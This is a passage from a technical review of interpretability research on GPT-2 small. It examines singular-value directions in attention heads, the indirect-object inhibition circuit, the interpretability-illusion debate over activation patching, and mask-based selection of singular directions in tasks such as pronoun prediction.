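### Removing or scaling one direction

To test the channels causally, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of the OV matrix to zero at a time, then split the edited matrix back into two factors so that the model could run as usual. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score runs from −1 to 1 and averages about 0.7 in the unmodified model.

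Removing the term with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it made little difference in head 7.3. Each edit changes only one of 64 terms in one of four heads that share the job, so a drop of this size is compatible with a "primary mechanism". In a harsher test, deleting everything in the inhibition heads except each head's term with the highest composition score lowered the inhibition score to about 0.3, a little under half its original value. Keeping the term with the largest singular value in each head instead left a score of only 0.04, so the size of a singular value is again a poor guide to what the model uses.

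In the second experiment, the researchers replaced a head's entire output with $\alpha v_k$ for various numbers $\alpha$ and measured where head 9.9 attended. They used $v_k$ because a rank-one term can write only along that direction. They ran this on 200 IOI prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. With 8.10.1, negative values of $\alpha$ shifted 9.9's attention away from the first name and positive values shifted it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. Random heads and other terms, including 8.3.0, didn't have this effect.

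The inserted vector comes from the weights, so it can't contain information about "Mary" or "John" and has to work by position. For 9.9 to act on it, the names themselves must carry a label like "first" or "second" that the keys can match. The signal that ACC++ found on "Kelly" ("second item in a parallel pair") looks like such a label. On unmodified prompts, the head's outputs also fall on opposite sides of zero along this direction, depending on which name comes first, so the model uses both signs.

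Editing the duplicate channel also changed which name 9.9 avoided. The experimenters added a vector from the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads. They scaled the vector along the plane's diagonal, so the channel may be one direction that the SVD split between two terms.

A one-dimensional channel is less remarkable in IOI because a single direction is enough to tell two names apart on any one prompt, just as three are enough for four answer letters. But the task didn't guarantee that this direction would be similar across prompts, or that a single singular term in each inhibition head would line up with it. We need a task with more than two options to find out how the channel handles them.

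### Finding the missing item in a list

Merullo and colleagues built the Laundry List task, in which a prompt names several objects to buy, then names all but one of them again, and the model has to supply the missing one. For instance, "Today, I need a pencil, a leash and a mug. First, I'll get the mug, then the pencil, and then the" should continue with "leash". They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20, and shuffled the second list so that the model couldn't just continue a repeated sequence. GPT-2 small tends to name the last object whether or not it is correct, and it gets worse as the list grows. Larger models of up to 6.9 billion parameters also get worse, but more slowly.

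The inhibition heads are very active here and attend to the objects that have already appeared twice. But scaling one direction could move head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. The experiment therefore used three directions at once. It set each coordinate to every multiple of 10 from −100 to 100 (9,261 combinations) and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most for each.

The three directions in this space are almost certainly 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1, one from each of the heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. The paper's text lists the third as "8.6.10", which would mean two directions from head 8.6 and none from 8.10. But the paper also says that 7.3 was the only inhibition head left out, and its plots show 8.10 with the term 8.10.1.

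The three-dimensional space turned out to be surprisingly orderly. Each object had its own region, and each object added to the list took up a new wedge between those of the first and last. A rough linear model explains why one direction wasn't enough. If the layers in between do little, 9.9's score for object $m$ is

$$\text{score}_m = a_m + \alpha_1 b_{m1} + \alpha_2 b_{m2} + \alpha_3 b_{m3}$$

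where the $\alpha$'s are the three coordinates. Take a single coordinate, and let its slopes for three objects be −2, 0 and 2. A large negative $\alpha$ selects the first object and a large positive one the third. The middle object can win only near zero, and only if it was already ahead. With three coordinates, each object can have a direction of its own in which its score rises fastest, and far from zero the regions become wedges.

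At around 9 or 10 objects the wedges became small and began to break up. In the linear model a wedge can shrink but never split, so other layers or the averaging over prompts must contribute to the breakup. Merullo and colleagues connect the shrinking and breakup with the language model's errors on long lists. They think the model has learned to represent the space but can't move around it well enough, and that the shrinking wedges limit how many items it can handle.

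To test this, the researchers placed the three coordinates in the region belonging to the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three-object lists. On eight-object lists it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. These results show that the three directions control which item the model retrieves, and that this control weakens as lists get longer, as expected from the shrinking wedges. The intervention doesn't fix the model's retrieval errors in practice, because choosing the region requires knowing the position of the right answer.

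### Patches that create their own pathway

All of these experiments intervene on a model and observe its output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already shown how this can mislead. Patching along a direction may make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places, even though the model never uses that direction to store their order.

Their example is a tiny network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first is disconnected, because its value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero.

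Patching along a unit vector $v$ replaces only the part of the hidden vector $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (h' \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

The hidden vector is $h = (1, 0, 1)$ when the network runs on 1 and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$ when it runs on 5. Patching the third unit from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two units that normally contribute nothing, changes the hidden vector to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The first unit, which is disconnected from the output, supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the second, which is normally dormant, passed it on. The third unit, which normally carries the number to the output, still holds 1. Patching the first or second unit alone leaves the output at 1.

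Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, which lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces the desired answers. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity cannot affect anything later in the model.

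They measured each patch in two ways. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before}}$$

so 0% means no change and 100% means a tie between the two names. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name. The last row of the table gives the corresponding result for the inhibition directions, by Merullo and colleagues.

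| What the experimenters patched | FLDD (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP of layer 8 | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
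| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5 | 45.1 |
| Three inhibition directions | 97.5 | 35 |

Three comparisons undermine the apparent partial success of the trained MLP direction. Patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, doesn't shift the answer toward the wrong name. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminates most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices.

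The trained direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. A patch there is also safer in principle, because everything that earlier layers pass to later ones at that token must go through the residual stream, leaving no other route for a dormant pathway to imitate. The researchers also computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, averaging this gradient over 2,000 examples so that information about particular names would cancel (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024, conference version). It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained direction, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The inhibition heads also write to the trained direction. These results are good evidence, independent of the singular vectors, that the order of the names travels along roughly one direction.

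### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such patches exist but regard them as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They argue that a model need not keep its hidden activity within the directions that later layers read, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

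Wu and colleagues make the point with the tiny network itself. The later layer reads only the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, so the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a part that the layer reads, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a part that it ignores, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching with the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test removes 80% of the effect of the only direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

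That number depends on whether we rescale the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to unit length, as the patching formula requires. If we do, the hidden vector becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the whole effect survives. A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would make the loss even larger, which appears to be a mistake. But the readable part of the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ points the same way, so with rescaling it passes the test too. Without rescaling, the test keeps 20% of the genuine direction's effect and 40% of the illusory one's. In both cases, the test fails to distinguish the two directions in this network.

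Makelov and colleagues had conceded something similar in a footnote. If we rotate the hidden units, the illusory direction takes the role of the genuine one, so the distinction is artificial in the tiny network. But they argue that in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it, and these are separate parts of the model. The disagreement is then about whether the boundaries between components should matter. If they should, an effect that disappears when we patch the whole MLP isn't evidence of what that MLP normally does.

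Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% means DAS found nothing in the MLP, and that FLDD can make a useless patch look effective. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50% even though the model's answer hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits usually have several parts carrying the same signal, so a part that reliably removes half of a logit difference of 3.5 matters even if it takes three such parts to change the answer. Several inhibition heads clearly contribute to the same effect, so FLDD seems the more informative measure for them.

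The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, also co-wrote the conference version, which says that the illusion seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. The reply raises a related objection to a factual recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts.

### Do the inhibition directions pass?

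Merullo and colleagues knew of the illusion and addressed it with the experiment in the last row of the table. Patching three one-dimensional subspaces between prompts that differ only in the order of the names gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. A baseline gave −8% and 0%, and a single vector optimised for the task gave 111.5% and 45.1%.

The comparison is a little generous. The baseline is the whole MLP of layer 8, which nobody expected to carry the signal. The 111.5% is for the gradient of the name movers' attention, whereas the direction that DAS trained on the model's answers reached 140.7% and 74.8%. Still, the three inhibition directions come from the weights without training, and on average they bring the model to about a tie.

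A high FLDD alone can't rule out the illusion. In the factual-recall experiment on the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed the model's answers when patched, even though patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

Singular terms can produce the illusion too, although a write direction has an advantage over an arbitrary one. When the head's reading $x u_k$ changes, the term adds more or less of the whole vector $v_k$, including the part that later heads read. But another term can cancel that part. Suppose that later heads read only the second of two coordinates, and that two terms write $(a, a)$ and $(a, -a)$. Together they write $(2a, 0)$, so later heads read zero. Patching the first term alone, with the value $a'$ from another prompt, gives $(a' + a,\, a' - a)$, so later heads now read $a' - a$, although the head normally sends them zero.

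Patching whole heads can rule this out. Wang and colleagues had done so for the four inhibition heads when they swapped the names' positions, and their result corresponds to an FLDD of about 128%. Patching the complete heads has a larger effect than patching the three directions, and the effect has the same sign, whereas the opposite happened with the MLP. The two studies used different prompts, so the exact ratio means little, but the inhibition directions seem to carry a large and genuine share of the signal.

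Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads process the order of the names in a very distributed way. They trained a direction on each head of layer 8 in turn, and the interchange accuracy was 0% every time. Accuracy stayed below 20% for heads 8.6 and 8.10 together. It reached about 48% for the layer's combined attention output and about 70% for the residual stream after it.

This need not contradict the finding that scaling 8.10.1 alone redirects 9.9, because the two experiments measure different things. Interchange uses a head's values on real prompts and counts only complete reversals, so a head that supplies a quarter of the signal scores zero. Scaling can amplify the same direction far beyond its usual size, and it measures attention rather than the answer. The modest effects of removing single terms also suggest that several heads each write part of the signal.

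### What later work confirmed and changed

The method has proved most reliable for finding connections. *Talking Heads* reports a second case, in Pythia-160M, where inhibition head 6.6 works mainly through one term, 6.6.2. Adding that term to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. The composition score can't be used in its current form for query and key links in models with rotary embeddings, such as Pythia-160M. Methods like Franco and Crovella's now trace signals on single prompts instead.

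*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses another method to rank the earlier heads that feed each role in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Leaving out layer 0, it finds an inhibition head upstream of the name movers in 100% of cases (median rank 4), a duplicate-token head upstream of the inhibition heads in 97% (median rank 2), and a previous-token head upstream of the induction heads in 98% (median rank 4). This last link showed no outlier in *Talking Heads* but is also strong, which fits the idea that it uses many directions. With layer 0 included, two more duplicate-token heads move to the top of the rankings, but they do so equally on prompts without a repeated name, so their rank is weak evidence about IOI.

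The approach also works in much larger models. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studies a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, focusing on heads that pick out the items in a list that meet some condition, such as a type of object or a profession. Swapping only selected singular terms of these heads' QK matrices carried the condition over to another prompt. The causality score was 0.766, and 0.752 on prompts unlike those used to choose the terms. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes every head as a set of gated channels, in which information passes between two tokens when they jointly activate a pair of QK singular vectors and an OV singular vector.

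The description of the inhibition heads as purely positional needs more qualification. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of the same heads by another method and finds that head 8.6 detects the repeated-name signal and writes a signal that suppresses certain names, which reaches the queries of name mover 9.6. It also finds a component of 8.6 that promotes female pronouns, but 9.6 makes little use of that component's output.

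The two accounts can both be right. Together, the inhibition heads also carry a weaker signal about the name, and 8.6.2 is only one of 64 terms in its head. Merullo and colleagues showed that this direction works by position, but the other 63 could do something else. Name mover 9.6 also seems mixed, since Ahmad and colleagues report separate directions in it for names, actions and grammatical cues. To test how cleanly head 8.6 divides the two signals, one could patch 8.6.2 and the rest of the head separately, first between prompts that differ only in the names and then between prompts that differ only in the order of the names.

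## Can a few directions reproduce what a whole head does in a task?

Merullo and colleagues mostly changed one direction at a time. A harder test is to switch off most of the model's directions at once and see whether it can still do the task. Ahmad and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small. They split the QK and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP layer into singular directions, then used gradient descent to choose which ones to keep for a given task. On IOI, the model stayed fairly close to its normal behaviour with about 9% of the directions kept. That is still roughly 3,200 directions, and the evidence for what any single one does is much weaker.

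### How the masks work

Each direction gets a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its singular value. The weights and the singular vectors stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p \,\Vert\, p_m\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p \,\Vert\, p_m\,\big] = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_m(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives to $t$ as the next token, and $p_m(t)$ is the masked model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the masked model gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the full model. The second term, an L1 penalty, pulls every mask toward zero. With $\lambda = 0.00015$, keeping a direction at full strength reduces the total loss only if it lowers the KL divergence by more than 0.00015. The masks are trained to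 match the full model's prediction rather than the right answer, so directions that lead the model into errors should be kept too.

Setting thousands of directions to zero could give later layers inputs unlike any they met in training. For the OV and MLP matrices, Ahmad and colleagues therefore fill the gap with readings from a corrupted prompt, meaning a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. If $x$ is the input on the original prompt and $x'$ the input on the corrupted one, term $k$ writes

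$$\sigma_k\,\big[\,m_k\,(x u_k) + (1-m_k)\,(x' u_k)\,\big]\,v_k^\top$$

Suppose the reading is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. A mask of 1 keeps the 4, a mask of 0 replaces it with −2, and a mask of 0.25 gives −0.5. This is a form of patching that can replace readings partially or fully, applied to every direction at once.

If a direction has the same reading on both prompts, though, its mask changes nothing, so the penalty drives the mask to zero even if later layers depend on the direction. The OV and MLP masks therefore pick out directions that distinguish the two prompts, and can miss others that the task needs.

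A masked QK term, by contrast, shrinks toward zero and nothing replaces it. Ahmad and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, adding scores from the corrupted prompt would mix two incompatible measures of similarity in one softmax. Second, the two prompts are worded so similarly that a corrupted score could be close to the original, and training would then switch off a useful term because there would be no penalty for doing so. The second reason seems right, but it applies equally to the OV and MLP directions, where they accept the problem.

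A mask of 0.5 therefore means half strength on the QK side and an even blend of two prompts on the OV side, so the two kinds of mask aren't comparable. Replacement and deletion can have very different effects, as Guo, Du and Chen (2026) show in *Beyond Importance*. On factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", they replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer at the last token with its output from another prompt. This disturbed the answer 2.3 times as much as deleting the output did (in mean squared change). The disturbance fell by more than half when both prompts were about the same kind of fact. The result of a replacement depends on what the two prompts have in common, and IOI prompts are nearly identical to their corrupted versions.

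### How close the masked model comes

Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks for the familiar IOI task and two others. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete sentences like "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make the second year later than the first. In the pronoun task, it continues "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", or a similar sentence about Mary with "she".

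| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | none given | 0.33 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. A KL divergence of 0.21 means that, on a geometric average, the masked model assigns about 19% less probability than the full model does to tokens sampled from the full model. The masked model is quite faithful on the pronoun task, but on IOI it loses nine points of accuracy and its top token differs from the full model's on nearly a quarter of the prompts.

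The 0.33 for Greater-Than looks bad but is hard to interpret. Any number above 14 correctly completes the treaty sentence, so the full model may give many correct answers similar probabilities, and a small disturbance could change which one ranks first. The KL divergence is barely higher than for IOI. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how much probability the masked model still gives to valid years, which would be a more useful measure.

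"Kept" means a mask above 0.01, so the count includes directions that are almost off. GPT-2 small has 64 QK and up to 65 OV directions in each of its 144 heads, plus about 1,537 in each of its 12 MLP layers, which makes roughly 37,000 in total. The masked models therefore use about 3,200 directions for IOI, 1,800 for Greater-Than and 1,200 for pronouns. (The paper also gives sparsity figures of around 99%, but these count the many directions with a singular value of zero, which the model couldn't have used anyway.)

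Ahmad and colleagues say that their masks reach a much lower KL divergence than keeping either the directions with the largest singular values or a random set does. They refer to their appendix for details, but it has no figures for either baseline. Neither baseline would be very hard to beat, since only the masks were trained, on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts. One could test whether the singular directions in particular matter by randomly rotating the directions inside each head, training new masks on the rotated directions, and comparing how many directions are needed to reach the same KL divergence.

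### Three directions in name mover 9.6

Whole heads already explain IOI reasonably well, so the more interesting claim is that a single head does several separate jobs. Ahmad and colleagues support this mainly with name mover 9.6. They picked QK directions with high mask values and looked at how much each one adds to the attention score for every token. They number the QK directions by strength, starting with $S_1$ as the strongest.

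$S_1$, with a mask of 0.53, picks out the first token of the prompt, giving it values 20 to 25 times larger than any other token's. $S_7$, with a mask of 0.64, separates names from actions: names get +3.52 on average and verbs such as "went" and "gave" get −4.44. These values are scores before the division by 8, so the gap of about 8 becomes about 1 in the softmax. Alone, $S_7$ would give a name about 2.7 times as much attention as a verb. $S_{28}$ has the highest mask of the three, 0.97, and its label is "entity salience". The first "Kevin" in a prompt gets 5.22, the second gets 2.07, and "the" gets 0.50.

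The first two labels fit their numbers well, but "entity salience" doesn't. Along $S_{28}$ the word "and" gets between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin", and "to" gets 1.93, nearly as much as that "Kevin". Someone who knew only the label wouldn't predict either result. In an IOI prompt "and" comes between the two names, so the direction might respond to the opening pair of names as a unit, or just to being early in the sentence. Moving the pair later in the sentence, or adding an "and" between two objects, would help distinguish these explanations.

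A bigger gap is that none of the three directions picks the right name, which is the behavior that makes 9.6 useful for IOI. In one of the paper's examples, "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the answer is "Jerry". $S_7$ gives "Jerry" 2.87 and "Mary" 2.78, which raises attention to "Jerry" relative to "Mary" by about 1%. $S_{28}$ lowers the score of a name's second mention, but the head also has to avoid the first mention of that name. So the labeled directions help explain why 9.6 attends to names, which is the simpler half of its job. The rest may come from other directions that the mask kept, or be spread thinly over many of them.

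The mask values don't establish how important each direction is, either. Ahmad and colleagues interpret a higher value as a stronger contribution. But training stops raising a mask when the benefit of a further increase would no longer outweigh the added penalty, so masks of 0.97 for $S_{28}$ and 0.53 for $S_1$ don't mean that $S_{28}$ matters nearly twice as much. A lower mask may also compensate for damage elsewhere. If training has dropped many of the terms that draw the head to names, halving its attraction to the first token would restore some of its attention to the names.

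For the IOI heads, the paper infers the roles from scores and doesn't remove or patch single directions. An easy test would be to drop $S_7$ from head 9.6 and see whether attention moves from "Mary" to "gave". *Weights Read and Write Features* runs a similar test on previous-token head 4.11, using QK components from a different decomposition. Editing the components that contribute most to the head's attention pattern suppressed its attention to the previous token at many positions.

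### Name movers 9.9 and 10.0

The other two name movers have similar directions. In head 9.9, $S_1$ and $S_7$ both pick out the first token. $S_{51}$ favors people's names, especially early ones, and disfavors repeats. $S_{16}$ gives the second mention of a name 2.31 less than the first, which cuts the second mention's attraction by about a quarter.

Ahmad and colleagues connect $S_{16}$ to the work of the inhibition heads. $S_{16}$ could be where those heads' signal arrives, but a direction that only detects repeated names in the keys would give the same numbers. Merullo and colleagues had already found which directions the inhibition heads use to steer 9.9, so one could test this connection by measuring how strongly each of 9.9's 64 QK directions reads one of them, such as the write direction of 8.10.1. If $S_{16}$ read it most strongly, that would be much better evidence for the connection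 than the similarity of the descriptions.

In head 10.0, $S_1$ and $S_5$ again pick out the first token, $S_7$ separates names from verbs as it does in 9.6, and $S_3$ lowers function words such as "the" and "and". $S_6$ favors names and places, including "Melissa", "Kelly" and "zoo".

$S_{20}$ is the only direction in the three heads that is claimed to favor the indirect object itself, and it gives the indirect object more attention in 54–59% of cases. Chance would be 50% if the comparison is with the other name. Ahmad and colleagues write that this closely mirrors the model's success rate on IOI, but they report 79% accuracy for the full model, and Wang and colleagues found 99.3% by the looser measure of which name scores higher. A direction like this can contribute a little to the answer, but it can't be what determines which name the head attends to.

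First-token directions appear in all three heads, and directions that contrast names with verbs appear in two. These directions are easy to describe, but they explain little about how a name mover differs from other heads that attend to nouns.

### Five directions for one job in head 9.1

In Greater-Than, by contrast, several directions of one head do the same thing. Head 9.1 attends to the token that Ahmad and colleagues call YY, evidently the last two digits of the first year ("14" in the example). Apart from the usual first-token direction, they list six directions that favor YY. $S_{31}$ scores YY higher than any other token on every prompt, and $S_3$ does so on 99.8% of them. $S_{59}$, $S_{37}$ and $S_{32}$ each do so on between 73% and 82%. All five have masks of 1.00.

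They interpret this as several independent components backing one another up. An alternative is that the head has one way of recognizing YY and that the SVD cuts across it, leaving a part in each of five directions. In either case "attends to the last two digits of the first year" covers all five, and is a shorter description of the head than the list. To decide between the two readings, we could remove $S_{31}$ alone. If the five really are backups, the head should still find YY. (Head 5.5 also has several directions that favor YY, one of them with an average score of 19.)

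The sixth direction, $S_{26}$, shows that a direction's token scores don't reliably predict its mask. It gives YY its highest score on 90.9% of prompts, more often than three of the directions that training kept, yet its mask is 0.00003. Its average score on YY is only 1.86, compared with 7.09 for $S_{31}$, so training may have dropped it because it was too weak. But size can't explain a case in head 6.9, where $S_7$ scores 4.32 on YY and has a mask near zero, while $S_{20}$ scores 4.90, picks out YY less often, and has a mask of 0.99. (The percentages for head 6.9 are all multiples of a sixth, so they may come from very few prompts.) Many directions point at the same token, so which ones training keeps could partly be luck. Training the masks again from other starting values would show how much.

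### Pronoun directions and the swap test

The paper's best causal evidence is for OV directions in the pronoun task. Ahmad and colleagues project the write directions onto the vocabulary and find several that clearly promote pronouns, which they call "logit receptors". The numbering of OV terms starts at 0, so 9.7.1 is the second-strongest term of head 9.7.

| OV term | Top tokens | Singular value | Reading on "he" prompts | Reading on "she" prompts | Mask |
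|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7.1 | His, his, He | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| 11.8.6 | his, His, him | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 1.00 |
| 10.9.0 | her, she, She | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
| 10.9.1 | her, she, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 0.82 |
| 11.7.0 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00001 |

On "he" prompts, 9.7.1 adds 1.0 (8.87 times 0.115) along its masculine direction, but on "she" prompts it subtracts 4.0. So the main effect of the "he" direction is to lower "he" when the sentence is about a woman, which a reader couldn't guess from its list of tokens.

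Term 11.7.0 has by far the largest singular value and a clearly feminine list, but training gave it a mask of almost zero. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't use it, because its reading hardly differs between the two kinds of prompt. That is true of the choice between "he" and "she", but the term still writes about 17 units toward feminine pronouns on every prompt, more than any other term in the table. Its mask is near zero because a corrupted prompt supplies almost the same 17 units. Nobody has reported the effect of deleting the term, which could be large. A reading this constant may come mostly from the head's bias, which the augmented matrix mixes into the singular directions.

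Two of these heads also contain directions for plural pronouns. In head 9.7, term 9.7.0 promotes "their" and "they", while 9.7.1 is masculine. Head 11.8 has a similar pair. The two directions in each pair have different outputs and their readings vary separately, so they are better evidence than the labels for 9.6 that one head can have several functions. A skeptic could still describe 9.7 as simply a pronoun head. In head 10.9, by contrast, the SVD produced two feminine directions that behave almost identically.

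To test whether the directions cause the prediction, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each direction's reading on a prompt with its average for the opposite gender. For 9.7.1 on a "he" prompt, this replaces a reading of around 0.115 with −0.453. They added the change, $(a'_k - a_k)\,\sigma_k v_k^\top$ summed over the chosen directions, to the final residual stream, and repeated the experiment with the change multiplied by factors of up to 20. The table gives the average lead of the correct pronoun over the other, and the share of correct predictions that flipped to the opposite pronoun.

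| Strength of the swap | Lead on "he" prompts | Flipped to "she" | Lead on "she" prompts | Flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.53 | | 2.84 | |
| 1 (natural) | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

According to the paper's main text, such interventions flip the pronoun "with perfect accuracy", but this is true only with amplification. Without it, the swap nearly always works in one direction and hardly ever in the other. This is odd, because the vectors added in the two cases are on average equal and opposite.

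Going from strength 1 to strength 2 lowers the lead by 2.72 on "he" prompts and by 2.74 on "she" prompts, so the swap is equally effective both ways. Extending the same straight line back to strength 0, where nothing has been swapped, gives leads of 1.62 and 3.75 instead of the measured 2.53 and 2.84. Both are off by 0.91 in favor of "she". The experiments that swapped only the masculine or only the feminine directions are off by 0.89 and 0.91, also in favor of "she". The swap can't cause a shift that is already there at strength 0. The shift probably comes from the way the experiment recomputes the logits, perhaps from a bias term that it treats differently.

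Without that shift, the swap at natural strength would bring both groups almost exactly to a tie (−0.19 and +0.10), and the contrast between 83.5% and 4.7% would probably shrink a great deal. The corrected result is also more informative than the amplified ones. The full model's preference differs by 5.37 logits between "he" and "she" prompts, and the swap moves it by about 2.7, so a small set of OV directions seems to supply half of the model's gender signal at the output. The masculine directions account for 1.0 of those 2.7 logits and the feminine ones for 1.7, so the two effects are additive, as expected.

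This is a good result, with two limits. First, the change goes directly into the final residual stream, bypassing the later layers, so a vector that points toward "she" is bound to raise the score of "she". The evidence is therefore the size of the effect at natural strength. Reversing the answer with a twentyfold push proves little. Second, Ahmad and colleagues don't report a control with random directions or the swap's effect on unrelated tokens, so the test doesn't establish that the effect is specific to gender.

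### Against circuits of whole heads

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads and kept 87% of the logit difference. Their experiment also left all 12 MLP layers in place, so it is fairer to count 38 parts. Ahmad and colleagues' masked model has about 3,200 parts, more than 80 times as many. But it uses only about a seventh as many directions, since the 26 heads contain about 3,300 and the intact MLP layers another 18,000.

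Neither count settles the comparison, because the two circuits aren't equally faithful and no common measure exists for them. The 87% measures only the gap between two names, whereas the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. A circuit could preserve the gap perfectly while making both names much less likely. The experiments also replace the missing parts differently. Wang and colleagues use averages over many prompts, while Ahmad and colleagues use values from one corrupted prompt, or nothing on the QK side. A matched comparison would be simple to run with the same code, by training a single mask per head and per MLP layer with the same loss and prompts, then plotting the KL divergence of both versions against the number of parts and the number of dimensions.

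The paper does show that the masks agree with the published circuit. The highest average QK masks belong to the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers (heads that lower the score of the right name). This is reassuring about the training, but it is evidence only that the method finds the right heads, which other methods also do. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole heads with an SVD of gradients across paraphrased prompts, and its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI on GPT-2 small are all in the known circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues see the main advantage of their method as needing no corrupted prompts, and they cite several studies in which a different choice of corrupted prompt led to a different circuit for the same task. The masks do rely on corrupted prompts, so this problem applies fully to them.

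Whole-head explanations can also be made smaller without splitting heads into directions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) finds that explaining a single copying prompt takes 61 heads in ordinary GPT-2 and 9 in a version trained further to make its attention sparse. However, the smaller explanation describes the modified model rather than ordinary GPT-2.

Work on whole heads has also covered larger models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) treats each head as one part in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, where the number of possible links between parts grows from 2,041 in GPT-2 small to 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. The singular-value masks don't seem to have been replicated on a larger model so far, and Ahmad and colleagues list this among the open questions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* covers the larger GPT-2 models, but it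 splits only the MLP matrices. The closest work on attention is the study of filter heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which didn't try to reproduce the rest of the model's behaviour with a small set of directions.

Even on GPT-2 small, a low KL divergence wouldn't show that the surviving directions are the units the model itself uses. The masks can scale a singular direction but can't rotate it, so if a function is spread across several singular directions, training has to keep all of them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their method less expressive, and suggest letting the directions move slightly during training. If that cut the 3,200 directions to a few hundred at the same KL divergence, most of the current count would be an artifact of the SVD.

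## When are singular vectors the wrong directions?

The SVD forces singular directions to be perpendicular, and a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 of them for each of its two matrices. The model's features, which are directions that each represent one property of the text, such as "this token is a name", don't have to meet either constraint. Related features may not be perpendicular, and there may be more features than the model has dimensions. In both cases the singular terms still add up exactly to the head's matrix, but any single singular direction can be a mixture of several features.

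### Two features at 45 degrees

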